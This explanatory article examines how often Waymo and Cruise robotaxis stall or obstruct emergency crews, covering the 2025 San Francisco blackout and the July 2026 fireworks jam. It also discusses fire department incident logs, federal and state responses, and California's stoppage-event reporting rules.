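The numbers are invented, except that Waymo did have about 70 remote agents on duty in February 2026, and they covered its whole fleet rather than one city. The table also leaves out the way requests bunch at random, which would cause some waiting even in the top two rows. Still, it shows why the number of stopped cars can jump suddenly. When the time between requests falls from 10 minutes to 5.2, the staff go from about half busy to fully busy, but hardly anybody on the street would notice. When it falls further, to 4 minutes, the number of stopped cars more than triples.

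Counting only stops of two minutes or more makes the change look even more sudden. If staff take requests in order, such a count would include almost none of the stops in the third row but all of those in the last row.

The real blackout was much milder than the worst row of the table. Waymo's cars took up to 11 hours to log 1,593 long stops, which would have taken about 11 minutes in that row. The cars probably sent requests to staff far less often than every two minutes, and the staff could probably keep up most of the time.

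A company that falls behind can add staff or take cars off the road. In the last row of the example, clearing the queue would take 160 staff instead of 70, and few companies could find 90 more trained people within the hour. The company could instead take 450 of the 800 cars off the road, but a car returning to the depot has to pass through the same dark junctions and may ask for help at each one. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides.

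If the power came back and cars again needed help only every 10 minutes, the queue in the example would clear in about 5 minutes. Real streets take longer to recover because the traffic that has backed up behind the stopped cars also has to clear.

The rule for when a car asks for help can also go wrong under such a load. In the traffic-cone example, the car should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 500. If overload makes the delay 20 times as harmful, that threshold rises to 1 in 25. Waymo has not said whether its cars take the length of the queue into account. If they don't, they keep asking at the usual rate even when an answer takes minutes and the car is standing in a junction.

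### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

This happened on a day when dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than average and the fire department 58% more. Most of the calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but a dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo for an hour couldn't handle them during that time.

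The fire department recorded two cases besides the car at the substation. In one, an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. to Natoma and 7th streets encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff asked the hotline to move the car at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and messaged the robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. The first crew got there within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit on its way. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

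In seven of the 42 incidents, stopped Waymos also blocked buses or trams run by Muni, the city's public transport service, delaying one by 41 minutes. According to SFMTA, its controllers heard of more cases than anyone recorded.

Waymo knew of two times first responders had to move its cars, while the city's records list at least four. The difference could easily come from officers who moved a car without telling Waymo.

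The situation in December may have been new to the help desk for cars, but the failure of the dispatchers' hotline should not have surprised Waymo. The hotline had failed in much the same way during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

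### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout was "a novel challenge" and that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic lights successfully. By the end of January 2026, it had made two changes. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so they can react earlier. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and should reduce the number of requests they send.

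Marking the area is probably more useful than an early alert, which helps only if the company uses the extra time to act. In the queue example, if each car sent a request every 6 minutes instead of every 2, 70 staff could handle the requests without the company hiring anyone or recalling cars. However, cars would cross more dark junctions without asking staff first.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. Its representatives said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. They would not say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would have enough to respond faster.

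Waymo argued to the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. The city wanted the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, have city agencies help test the plans, and make the requirements stricter as fleets grow. The city's case for linking the rules to fleet size is strong, because a shared failure can stop more cars when the fleet is larger. A fault that strands 5% of the cars on the road would strand 15 out of 300, or 60 out of 1,200.

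First responders have moved many stalled robotaxis using the steering wheel and pedals, according to the *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Robotaxis built without those controls would need a tow truck.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

Waymo's next mass stall in San Francisco happened on the day of a planned fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed to traffic, and more than 100,000 people went to the waterfront to watch. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to limit where riders could call a car and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars.

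The first reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 p.m., according to the New York Times report in The Star. Several of the cars ran out of battery. Tow trucks couldn't get to them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours, the city's emergency management department said. Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

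Dozens of Waymos were stranded in the Presidio, a park and former army base beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In a statement to the station, Waymo put the number at "several". A witness who filmed the jam counted about 20 stuck cars, and a video from another part of the park showed more.

Several shared causes probably combined that night, including the crowd itself. The wait for a clear gap between pedestrians can be calculated in the same way as the wait behind a double-parked van. If a car needs a 6-second gap and people cross at random at 20 a minute, it waits about 13 seconds on average. At 60 people a minute, it waits more than six and a half minutes. A human driver who edges forward and accepts a 3-second gap would wait about 16 seconds in the denser crowd. These figures are illustrative,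 but every Waymo in a given crowd would hold back for a similar reason.

Many people in the area also lost phone service, and Waymo's remote staff may have lost touch with some cars for the same reason. Philip Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with working communications, a few dozen remote assistants would be too few for 100 cars stuck at once. He was describing how such a jam could arise, and Waymo hasn't confirmed that it lost contact with cars or had too few assistants that night.

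Waymo confirmed that some of its cars ran out of charge and needed towing during the July 4th traffic in San Francisco, but did not say how many (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Electric cars use little power to move in slow traffic. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kW in total, which is a guess, three hours in a jam would use 9 kWh, about a tenth of the capacity of the Jaguar's battery. The cars that ran out had therefore probably started the evening with nearly empty batteries, or were on their way to charge when the traffic caught them. If low charge was the problem, Waymo could send only well-charged cars to the next big event.

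A flat battery is also worse than an unanswered request for remote help, because no remote worker can fix it. A truck has to reach the car, which helps block the road.

At least two other Waymos drove over lit fireworks that night, and one, which was empty, caught fire. Rose Peterson was in the other when a man lit a firework on the road in front of it. The car drove over the firework as it exploded, continued, and then stalled at another junction, where she and her fiancée got out and walked.

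### How much of the jam was Waymo's fault

Mayor Daniel Lurie's letter to the state's transportation secretary placed much of the blame on Waymo. He wrote that by the end of the show, its cars "became immobilized in travel lanes", blocking key streets and bringing traffic to a standstill (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Lurie also wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). If so, emergency crews no longer had the method that had worked, though slowly, during the blackout.

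Uber also blamed Waymo in an email to the Board of Supervisors, arguing that with so few ways in and out, a few blocked roads could affect the whole network. A long line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, which connects to one of the Presidio's main roundabouts. But Uber competes with Waymo for riders, and its own data suggest that heavy traffic was also a cause. At 9 p.m., before the fireworks started, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less. Uber said this was twice as bad as on a busy air show Saturday the previous October.

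More people had come than the city expected, many of them by car, and the SFMTA apologised for its own failures in running public transport that night. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wanted the state to consider banning Waymos during major events, but he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". The traffic would probably have been terrible anyway, and the Waymos made it worse by blocking roads that would otherwise have been slow. Waymo said that its cars "contributed to congestion" in the Presidio.

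### Are crowds and power cuts edge cases?

Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp blamed the July jam on "a number of factors" and, in defending the company's recent recalls, said that the rate of edge cases was falling. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on policy and automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, questions the term. He told The New York Times that tens of thousands of people gathering for a marathon or festival is a normal weekend in a big city, and that some of these situations are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation".

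Both can be right, because a situation that nobody trained the cars to handle may still be common on the street. One Waymo car may drive for years without meeting a crowd of 100,000, while San Francisco has to manage large crowds every year. Raifman also called Waymo's failures foreseeable, which is convincing at least for 4 July, because the date, the place and the bridge closure were all known in advance. A blackout comes without warning, but Peskin had named power cuts as a danger in 2023.

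Waymo replied to Lurie that it had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend. That is evidence that a big event need not lead to a mass stall, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. The Super Bowl and the World Cup games were in Santa Clara, about 40 miles from San Francisco, which hosted only the surrounding festivities. The All-Star Weekend was in February 2025, when Waymo had a few hundred cars in the area, compared with well over a thousand later.

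Karp's falling rate doesn't remove the concern about mass stalls either. If the chance that a car gets stuck in a given crowd halves while the number of cars there quadruples, twice as many cars block the road. For a city, the number of cars stuck in one place at one time matters more than the average per mile, and a company can reduce the number stuck together by keeping cars away from crowds.

### Taking the cars off the road in advance

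Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, during a storm that flooded parts of San Francisco. It had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That morning, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes still open, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard.

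Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo paused service throughout the Bay Area ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Lurie, who had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, thanked the company.

Pausing service early avoids having to recall cars through streets where traffic has already broken down, but it works only when somebody can see the trouble coming. If half of Waymo's California rides are in the Bay Area, a pause there also removes about 25,000 rides a day. In July, Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from major events could help for a while but couldn't be permanent, because a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

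## What happens when robotaxis meet firefighters, police and people directing traffic?

A company can take its cars off the road before a storm, but it can't predict house fires or heart attacks. San Francisco's busiest fire engine was answering about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). The city's fire chief, her deputy and other city officials showed these slides to state regulators on 7 August 2023, three days before the CPUC voted on expanding both services.

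### Why an emergency scene is hard for the software

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street where a house is on fire. Its map shows an open road, but in the past few minutes a fire engine parked at an angle, hoses, people working in the road, and perhaps yellow tape have closed it.

One night in June 2022, a driverless car stopped in front of filled supply hoses on Anza Street, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph, according to San Francisco Fire Department incident reports. The stop suggests that the sensors had detected the hoses and the software then judged them safe to cross. Software that ranks objects by the damage a collision would do, as Waymo's apparently did with the utility pole in Phoenix, could rank a hose as harmless because driving over it would barely affect the car. However, the firefighter at the far end may lose water.

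Caution tape is as difficult for robotaxis as the driveway chains that Waymo's cars hit, and for the same reasons. During a windstorm on 21 March 2023, falling trees brought down overhead trolleybus wires on Clay Street, and firefighters closed the block with caution tape and boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a low wire on their roof equipment, went through a second line of tape and dragged the wire uphill for half a block until its tension stopped them. The transport agency had already cut power to the wires.

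Gestures are harder still, because an officer's signal outranks the traffic light. When an officer waves a car through a red light, the software has to work out that this person is in charge, that the wave is for this car and that it means "go" before the car can do something its own checks would normally block. If the car obeyed anyone who waved, a prankster could send it into cross traffic, and if it ignored everyone, it could drive into a fire scene.

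Shouting at the cars doesn't help much either. *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, NPR) describes police footage of a fire near Golden Gate Park on 9 February 2023, in which an officer tells a Waymo to go back, then talks of lighting a flare to keep it off the water line. The police got the car into park and waited for Waymo to collect it.

Stopping is usually the safe choice when a car is unsure, but it can block emergency vehicles. Just after 4 a.m. on 5 April 2022, Engine 12 was heading for a fire when it came up behind a rubbish truck making a collection on 17th Street. The engine would normally have gone round, but a Cruise car coming the other way stopped right beside the truck, and the engine couldn't pass until the truck's driver ran over and moved the truck. Drivers learn to stop for an approaching siren, but the Cruise car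 should have kept going for another few metres, and most human drivers would have seen why. An officer who read the report imagined a worse case, in which two robotaxis wait side by side at a red light and neither will cross it to let an engine through.

A stopped robotaxi may also start moving again at a bad moment. On 20 April 2023, a Cruise car stopped next to an engine at a fire on Sacramento Street, then edged towards the firefighters and their hoses until the crew chocked a front tyre. A creeping car is more trouble for a fire crew than a parked one because somebody has to watch it.

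### The fire department's log

By 8 August 2023, the department had 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its staff or equipment, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site. Kerr gave the same number and said it covered six months. The department's file starts in April 2022, but about 50 of the reports are from 2023, according to the city's slides.

Reports were becoming more frequent. By the start of May 2023, Mission Local had published about 15. If those were all that existed, the fire department added about 40 in the next 14 weeks, or nearly three a week. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said five had come in the last week. In June the department stopped filing the reports as "Unusual Occurrence" and began filing them as "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

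Nicholson and colleagues sorted the incidents into five kinds. The cases below, all from 2023, illustrate them.

| Kind of interference | Example | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the way to an emergency | 16 April: a Cruise car blocks an engine bringing the water supply to a call on Geary Boulevard | The call was a false alarm |
| Blocking a fire station | 7 June: a Waymo keeps Engine 2 inside its station on Powell Street | Switching the car to manual mode took over 8 minutes |
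| Driving into a scene | 24 January: a Cruise car stops on a hose, between a crew and its engine | The car moved 5 minutes after an officer reached its operator |
| Hitting or nearly hitting people or equipment | 9 May: a Cruise car runs over several hoses outside a station | Damage of several thousand dollars |
| Driving unpredictably near responders | 21 March: a Waymo makes room for a fire vehicle on Dolores Street, then swings back towards it | The fire vehicle's driver accelerated away |

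Fire crews wrote these reports when they had time and thought it worth doing, so the log probably misses many minor cases. It also includes a few that hardly matter, such as a car that passed a hose drill and pulled over. The log covers only driverless cars, so it can't show whether human drivers get in the way as often, though it's hard to imagine a human doing some of what the cars did. On 22 January 2023 a firefighter shouted twice at a Cruise car driving towards the hoses, banged on its bonnet and finally smashed its window to make it stop.

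The consequences were mostly small, partly through luck. The engine on Geary Boulevard was going to a false alarm. On 21 March a Waymo blocked a battalion chief's vehicle for about a minute, but the department had already cancelled the call. On 4 May a driverless car kept a crew from leaving its station for a fire in a rubbish skip, and the department cancelled that call too. But on 14 July a Cruise car blocked both places where a truck could have set up its ladder outside a burning, fully occupied apartment building, and it didn't move during the 30 seconds the truck waited.

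At the August meeting, Cruise's Prashanthi Rao Raman replied that its cars had driven more than 3 million miles safely and that most of those miles "go unnoticed". This is a fair point about how often problems occur, but it doesn't explain them. Kerr reported that neither company had directly answered why its cars responded to emergency vehicles this way.

### Getting the car to move

When a robotaxi is in the way, a firefighter has to get its window down, reach a remote worker at the company and describe the problem. The worker has to understand the problem and send advice, which the car then has to act on. Each of these steps failed at some point in 2023.

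On 29 March the window of a Cruise car took several minutes to open. On 9 May a Waymo stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station, and a remote worker told a firefighter that neither of them could move the Waymo. The window then rolled up mid-conversation. The fire truck eventually drove round the block to let the Waymo out.

In the clearest case, on 25 April, Truck 11 met a Waymo head-on in Roanoke Street, which has a single lane between rows of parked cars. The Waymo stopped within ten feet and its windows went down. An officer asked the remote worker to send it into the driveway next to it. The worker answered, "Yes, I understand," but the car stayed where it was, and the officer told the truck's driver to back out. Waymo's 2024 example of an agent clearing a narrow street shows at least that a tool for moving a car out of the way now exists.

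Nicholson and colleagues argued that no such chain of calls could match eye contact, a simple gesture or a word with a driver. They also pointed out that an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the junction to talk to a remote worker about one car. When the city reviewed sample incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies cited errors by their own remote staff.

At the time, Waymo responded mainly by training first responders. By June 2023 it had trained 2,500, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments, and held over 100 sessions. These covered topics such as how a car reacts to lights and sirens, how to disconnect its power and where to get help. The city replied that the content didn't address the current problems, and that separate courses for each company took up scarce time. It wanted the companies to improve the cars instead, so that they recognised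 tape, cones and wires and responded at once to a person directing traffic.

The robotaxi companies and the fire service got on better than this suggests. A fire official told Mission Local in spring 2023 that the companies had "made every effort to work with us", but that "they do not have a good product".

The biggest practical change since then is that responders can now often move a Waymo themselves, as police did in Austin and emergency crews did during San Francisco's blackout. This can save minutes of waiting for a roadside team, but it also gives the company's job to the people with the least time for it. Nicholson made the same objection to the whole arrangement in 2023, when she said it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles" and that her crews couldn't be paying attention to a robotaxi "when we've got ladders to throw".

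The objection matters more when the override is part of a company's plan for emergencies than when it is a last resort. A crew of four that spends five minutes freeing a car loses a combined 20 minutes of work, and if only one of them goes, the other three are a person short. The override can also fail, as it reportedly did on 4 July 2026.

Waymo accepted some of the criticism at the supervisors' hearing on the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quoted Sam Cooper of Waymo as saying of the delays in reaching its staff, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard." Cooper said the company now kept a line of communication open for large events. Waymo also planned to update its training for first responders on stalled cars. Better instructions would help firefighters move the cars, but firefighters would still have to move them.

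### Austin's ambulance and the federal letter

The Austin case happened during a mass shooting that killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026. According to The Austin Chronicle, Roger Patterson, a commander in the county's ambulance service, told a council hearing on 29 April that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the call and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

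Waymo didn't attend the hearing. In a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company said it had already answered all the questions from the five council offices that requested the hearing and had briefed more than 15 city officials. It said it had also given them a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The private briefings may well have contained more technical detail than a public hearing would have, but they left residents unable to judge whether the explanation was good or the planned changes were enough.

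In a letter dated 8 July 2026 to all developers of driverless cars, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), described "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Most of these problems resemble those in the San Francisco log from three years earlier.

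Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term safety engineers use when a system works as designed but is still unsafe in some situations because the design doesn't handle them well enough. He also rejected the industry's usual label for emergency scenes, writing that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". San Francisco's figure of 25 calls a day for one engine supports this.

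The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point to Waymo, which has by far the most cars. The letter is good evidence that the problem persisted but poor evidence of how often it occurred. At the earlier rate of three fire department reports a week for every 500 cars, Waymo's 1,200 cars in the Bay Area would lead to about seven reports a week. Fewer than seven would mean that the cars had improved, even if they got in firefighters' way more often than in 2023.

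Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Press reports described this more strongly, as a deadline for the companies to present fixes. By August the agency had met several of the developers. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said it wasn't clear how NHTSA would punish a company for something that can bring a human driver a fine or even jail. In California, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle costs a driver $490 and a point on the licence, according to the city's slides.

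NHTSA has stronger tools, since it can investigate defects and press for recalls. It is also planning safety standards and preparing its first major guidance for developers of automated cars since 2017, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, an NHTSA press release that accompanied the letter.

### When a person replaces the traffic light

On 20 November 2026 Waymo announced a recall over its cars' behaviour at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers wrote that the cars had failed to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, the two accounts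 suggest that the car stopped when told to, then set off after it lost sight of the officer.

If so, the software recognized the gesture but didn't retain it for long enough. A 12 m bus passing between the car and the officer would hide the officer for about 2.7 seconds at 10 mph and nearly nine at walking pace. A car that drops the instruction after five seconds would handle the faster bus correctly, but would go back to obeying the traffic light while the slower one was still passing and the officer's arm was still up. A car that retains the instruction for a minute avoids this, but may sit at a green light for the rest of that minute after the officer has gone. Human drivers don't need a timer because they know the officer is still behind the bus.

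Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, but the update may not have solved the problem. The same month, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymos that pass stopped school buses, because most of the violations had happened after the company said it had installed a fix.

Other cases would be difficult even for a car with a perfect memory. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer diverts it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. After a crash or in a power cut, a passer-by may direct traffic, and most drivers comply. Hogan's explanation is that driving is partly social behaviour, and people can improvise arrangements that no rulebook covers. Another example is a police traffic break on a freeway, which also gave a Waymo trouble that November.

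The car can't rely on its remote staff alone. They can confirm from the camera pictures that an officer is waving, but by the time they answer, the officer may be signalling something else. The November recall suggests that Waymo wants the car to handle these signals on board.

### The rules that followed

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, lets police officers send the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV's 2026 regulations include emergency response duties, and the state now requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the blackout, the dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes.

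The 30-second answering rule covers only part of the delay. In the 2023 cases with recorded times, much of the wait came after someone at the company had answered. On 24 January an officer waited five more minutes after reaching Cruise, and the crew on Sacramento Street spent eight to ten minutes on the phone before the car backed out. A company could follow the rule every time and still leave a fire engine stuck. In 2023 the city asked for cars to respond immediately, and a limit on how long a car may block an emergency vehicle would come closer to that.

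US Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies just south of San Francisco, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July 2026. The bill would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline and give emergency services their response plans, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Public officials would be able to geofence an area, which means marking it on a digital map so that driverless cars stay out. NHTSA would have to write national emergency standards, including a minimum standard for how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi.

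Mayor Daniel Lurie backed the bill and said that San Francisco wanted robotaxis on its streets. Waymo's head of federal policy, Tiffany Moore, supported a federal framework and "efforts to standardize how AV developers engage with first responders", but her statement did not endorse this bill. A common standard would address the city's complaint about having to learn a different procedure for each company. But the bill as announced included no money for the extra training that public safety agencies would need, which Mullin acknowledged was an obstacle.

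Geofencing is probably the most useful of these measures for a fire that lasts for hours, since it keeps new cars from arriving without anyone having to gesture to them. It helps less in the first few minutes. During the blackout, the city messaged the companies about the Grant Avenue fire, but a Waymo still got in the crews' way. A fence around the building also doesn't cover the streets that lead to it, so it would not have helped Engine 12, which met the Cruise car on 17th Street before reaching the fire.

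## How often do robotaxis get stuck, and how good are the counts?

Nobody outside Waymo and its state regulators knows how often the company's cars get stuck on an ordinary day. Cities log the cases people report to them, and journalists collect incidents. Since 2025 Waymo has also had to send California a record of every long stop. That record is by far the most complete, but Waymo claims its stoppage data are confidential.

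### What people report to a city

San Francisco's figures come from phone calls and staff reports. According to SFMTA, the city identified 42 incidents on the day of the December 2025 blackout. Of these, 32 were reported through 311, the city's non-emergency line, seven through 911, three by fire department leaders and three by Muni drivers. These add up to 45, presumably because some incidents were reported through more than one channel. About three quarters of the count therefore depended on someone deciding to call 311 about a stuck car.

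Each incident counts once, no matter how long it lasted or how many cars it involved. About a quarter of the 42 incidents involved more than one robotaxi.

The blackout is a rare case where we can estimate how much such a count misses, because Waymo disclosed its own total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or 38 for every incident in the city's count. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover slightly different hours and Waymo's covers only the area without power.

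If the same ratio held on the ordinary Saturday a week earlier, when the city identified six incidents, there would have been about 230 long stops that day. But people may report a larger or smaller share of stops when the lights are on. If they report one stop in 10, the total would be 60, and if they report one in 100, it would be 600. Six is also a small count, and chance alone could produce it if the long-run Saturday average were as low as two or as high as 13.

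The record from 2022 and 2023 is weaker still. Fortune recalled after the blackout that, in the months before the CPUC's vote of August 2023, San Francisco's transport and fire leaders flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. A Waymo representative had told Fortune (2023) that such events were infrequent for the number of miles its cars had driven. Both accounts could be true, but it was hard for outsiders to check because the companies were trying to keep basic operating data confidential, which city officials criticised at the time.

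California's new data on robotaxi stalls include none from Cruise. San Francisco wanted the California Public Utilities Commission to make companies report every unplanned stop since driverless service began, but the commission started the requirement on 1 January 2025. By then, Cruise's driverless cars had been off the state's streets for more than a year.

### Austin's log

Austin also tracked 73 robotaxi complaints between July 2023 and 10 December 2024, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). Fire and police officials made 31, and residents or city employees made the rest. City staff classed nearly 30% as near misses, so a good part of the complaints have little to do with stuck cars.

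Cruise accounts for 53 of the complaints and Waymo for 19. The monthly gap is wider, because Cruise paused its service at the end of 2023. If nearly all of its complaints date from before the pause, Cruise drew about nine a month, while Waymo drew about one a month over the whole period. Cruise's cars may have driven worse, or there may have been more of them on the road, but separating the two explanations would require fleet sizes or mileage.

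The log also starts about six months after Cruise removed its safety drivers in Austin, so it leaves out the cars that cyclists saw turning into a bike lane in January 2023.

### CNN's hundreds of incidents

In 2026 CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars. According to a summary by the San Francisco news site SFist, the cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews and driven into flooded streets. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers are frequently called to help with stalled robotaxis.

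CNN's review draws on several cities and many types of record, so it is useful for identifying the kinds of things that go wrong. It is a poor guide to how often they happen, because CNN was looking for failures and its sources include few uneventful trips. The incidents also vary widely. Some involve riders asleep in the back seat whom Waymo asked police to check on, and others involve suspects who used a Waymo as a getaway car.

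Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true of the ones CNN found, but the blackout suggests that such records can miss most stalls. If CNN had found 500 incidents in a year with 26 million rides, that would be one in 52,000 rides. If its sources included only one case in 38, as San Francisco's did during the blackout, the real figure would be about one in 1,400 rides. That is still a small fraction, but it amounts to 52 incidents a day, enough for a city to notice.

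Better records would help, but companies don't have to report most near misses. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring it there, and their bill failed.

### California's definition of a stuck car

The CPUC's November 2024 decision, numbered 24-11-002, tried to replace this patchwork with one definition. A robotaxi has a "stoppage event" if it passes three tests:

- The car came to a complete stop.
- It could not proceed without outside help.
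- The stop lasted longer than a set time.

Routine stops, such as those at red lights or for passengers, don't count by themselves. Outside help includes advice from remote staff and visits from a roadside team, a firefighter or anybody else.

The set time is 30 seconds for fleet-wide totals and two minutes for reports on individual stops. The commission chose two minutes to catch the stops most likely to be disruptive or hazardous without overloading its staff with reports of minor ones.

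For each stop of two minutes or more, the company must give the start and end times and the exact location. It must also answer a set of yes-or-no questions about what the car was blocking. Besides traffic lanes, bike lanes and crosswalks, these cover:

- a lane reserved for public transport, a bus or tram stop, or the path of a bus or tram
- the way in or out of a fire station
- the path of emergency crews driving with lights and sirens, or the area inside an emergency scene
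- a junction or a kerb ramp
- the space within 7.5 feet (2.3 m) of a railway or tram track

The report must also show whether a passenger was in the car, whether that passenger reached the original destination, and how the stop ended. If staff had to go to the car, the company gives the times they set out and arrived.

The fleet totals are less detailed and include the number of manual removals, the average and median length of stops, and the percentage of stops that ended in a removal. The commission's list does not include the total number of stops, but anyone with the other figures could calculate it. For example, if a company reported 40 removals in a month, and these were 2% of its stops, it had 2,000 stops.

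### What the definition leaves out

Because a stoppage event requires outside help, the count leaves out some of the delays that annoy other drivers most. A robotaxi that waits five minutes behind a double-parked van for a gap in oncoming traffic isn't counted if it eventually passes without help. Robotaxis queuing behind it aren't counted either, unless they need help themselves. By this definition, the line of 23 Waymos on Brannan Street could have been a single event, or none.

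The clock can also overstate or understate how long a robotaxi was stuck. It starts when the car stops, even if the stop was routine at first. Suppose a robotaxi waits 50 seconds at a red light, fails to move when the light turns green, and gets an answer from remote staff 75 seconds later. The 125-second stop needs an individual report, though the car held up traffic for only 75 seconds. The clock stops when the car moves again, so a robotaxi that gets stuck for 100 seconds, creeps forward two metres and gets stuck for another 100 seems to have had two short events instead of one long one.

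In March 2023, a Waymo blocked a battalion chief's vehicle for about a minute. The stop would have been under the two-minute threshold for an individual report, though two minutes is a long time for a fire crew.

The counts may also miss cars that aren't available to passengers. The commission requires individual reports for stops "in passenger service", which its collision rules define as waiting for a request, driving to a pick-up or carrying somebody. If the same definition applies to stops, a car that stalls on its way back to the depot could go unreported. Waymo evidently used a broader definition after the blackout, since its total covered the period up to 11 p.m., five hours after it had suspended rides.

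### The case for counting only retrievals

CPUC staff first proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition, the fallback state in which a car usually stops. Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox wanted to report only the cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. They pointed out that the DMV requires cars to have this fallback, and that reaching it doesn't always indicate a safety or operational problem. A trade group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, argued that the data had no bearing on safety. The association and Waymo also warned that the public could misread figures that included routine stops.

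San Francisco took the opposite view and suggested that a report of every call for remote help could be useful. At Cruise's 2023 rate of one remote session every four to five miles, a fleet driving Waymo's 4 million miles a week would generate 800,000 to a million reports a week, most of them trivial.

An advantage of counting retrievals is that it only requires knowing whether a worker went to the car. Deciding whether a car could have moved without remote advice often takes judgement, as Waymo has said about its own data.

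But a count of retrievals would have missed more than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout, some of them at dark junctions. At most 63 ended with somebody collecting the car. The count would also have included some cars that, according to Waymo, were parked out of the flow of traffic.

The commission adopted Waymo's suggested term, "stoppage event", in place of "immobilization", but refused to limit the reports to cars carrying passengers. It reasoned that an empty car might have been on its way to someone who was left waiting.

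### What the public can see

The first reports with stoppage data were due on 1 May 2025, but the public learns little about stoppages from them. On the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, every paid-service report from January 2025 to June 2026 carries a note that Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of the report, that the claims are "under review", and that those parts are redacted. The note first appears on the report for spring 2022, so some of these claims had been pending for more than four years when the commission last updated the page in August 2026.

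Reports on free pilot rides have become less open. In its 2024 decision, the commission wrote that no company had ever claimed confidentiality for them. Waymo and Zoox began claiming it with their reports for April to June 2025, the first period for which larger pilot programmes had to include stoppage data.

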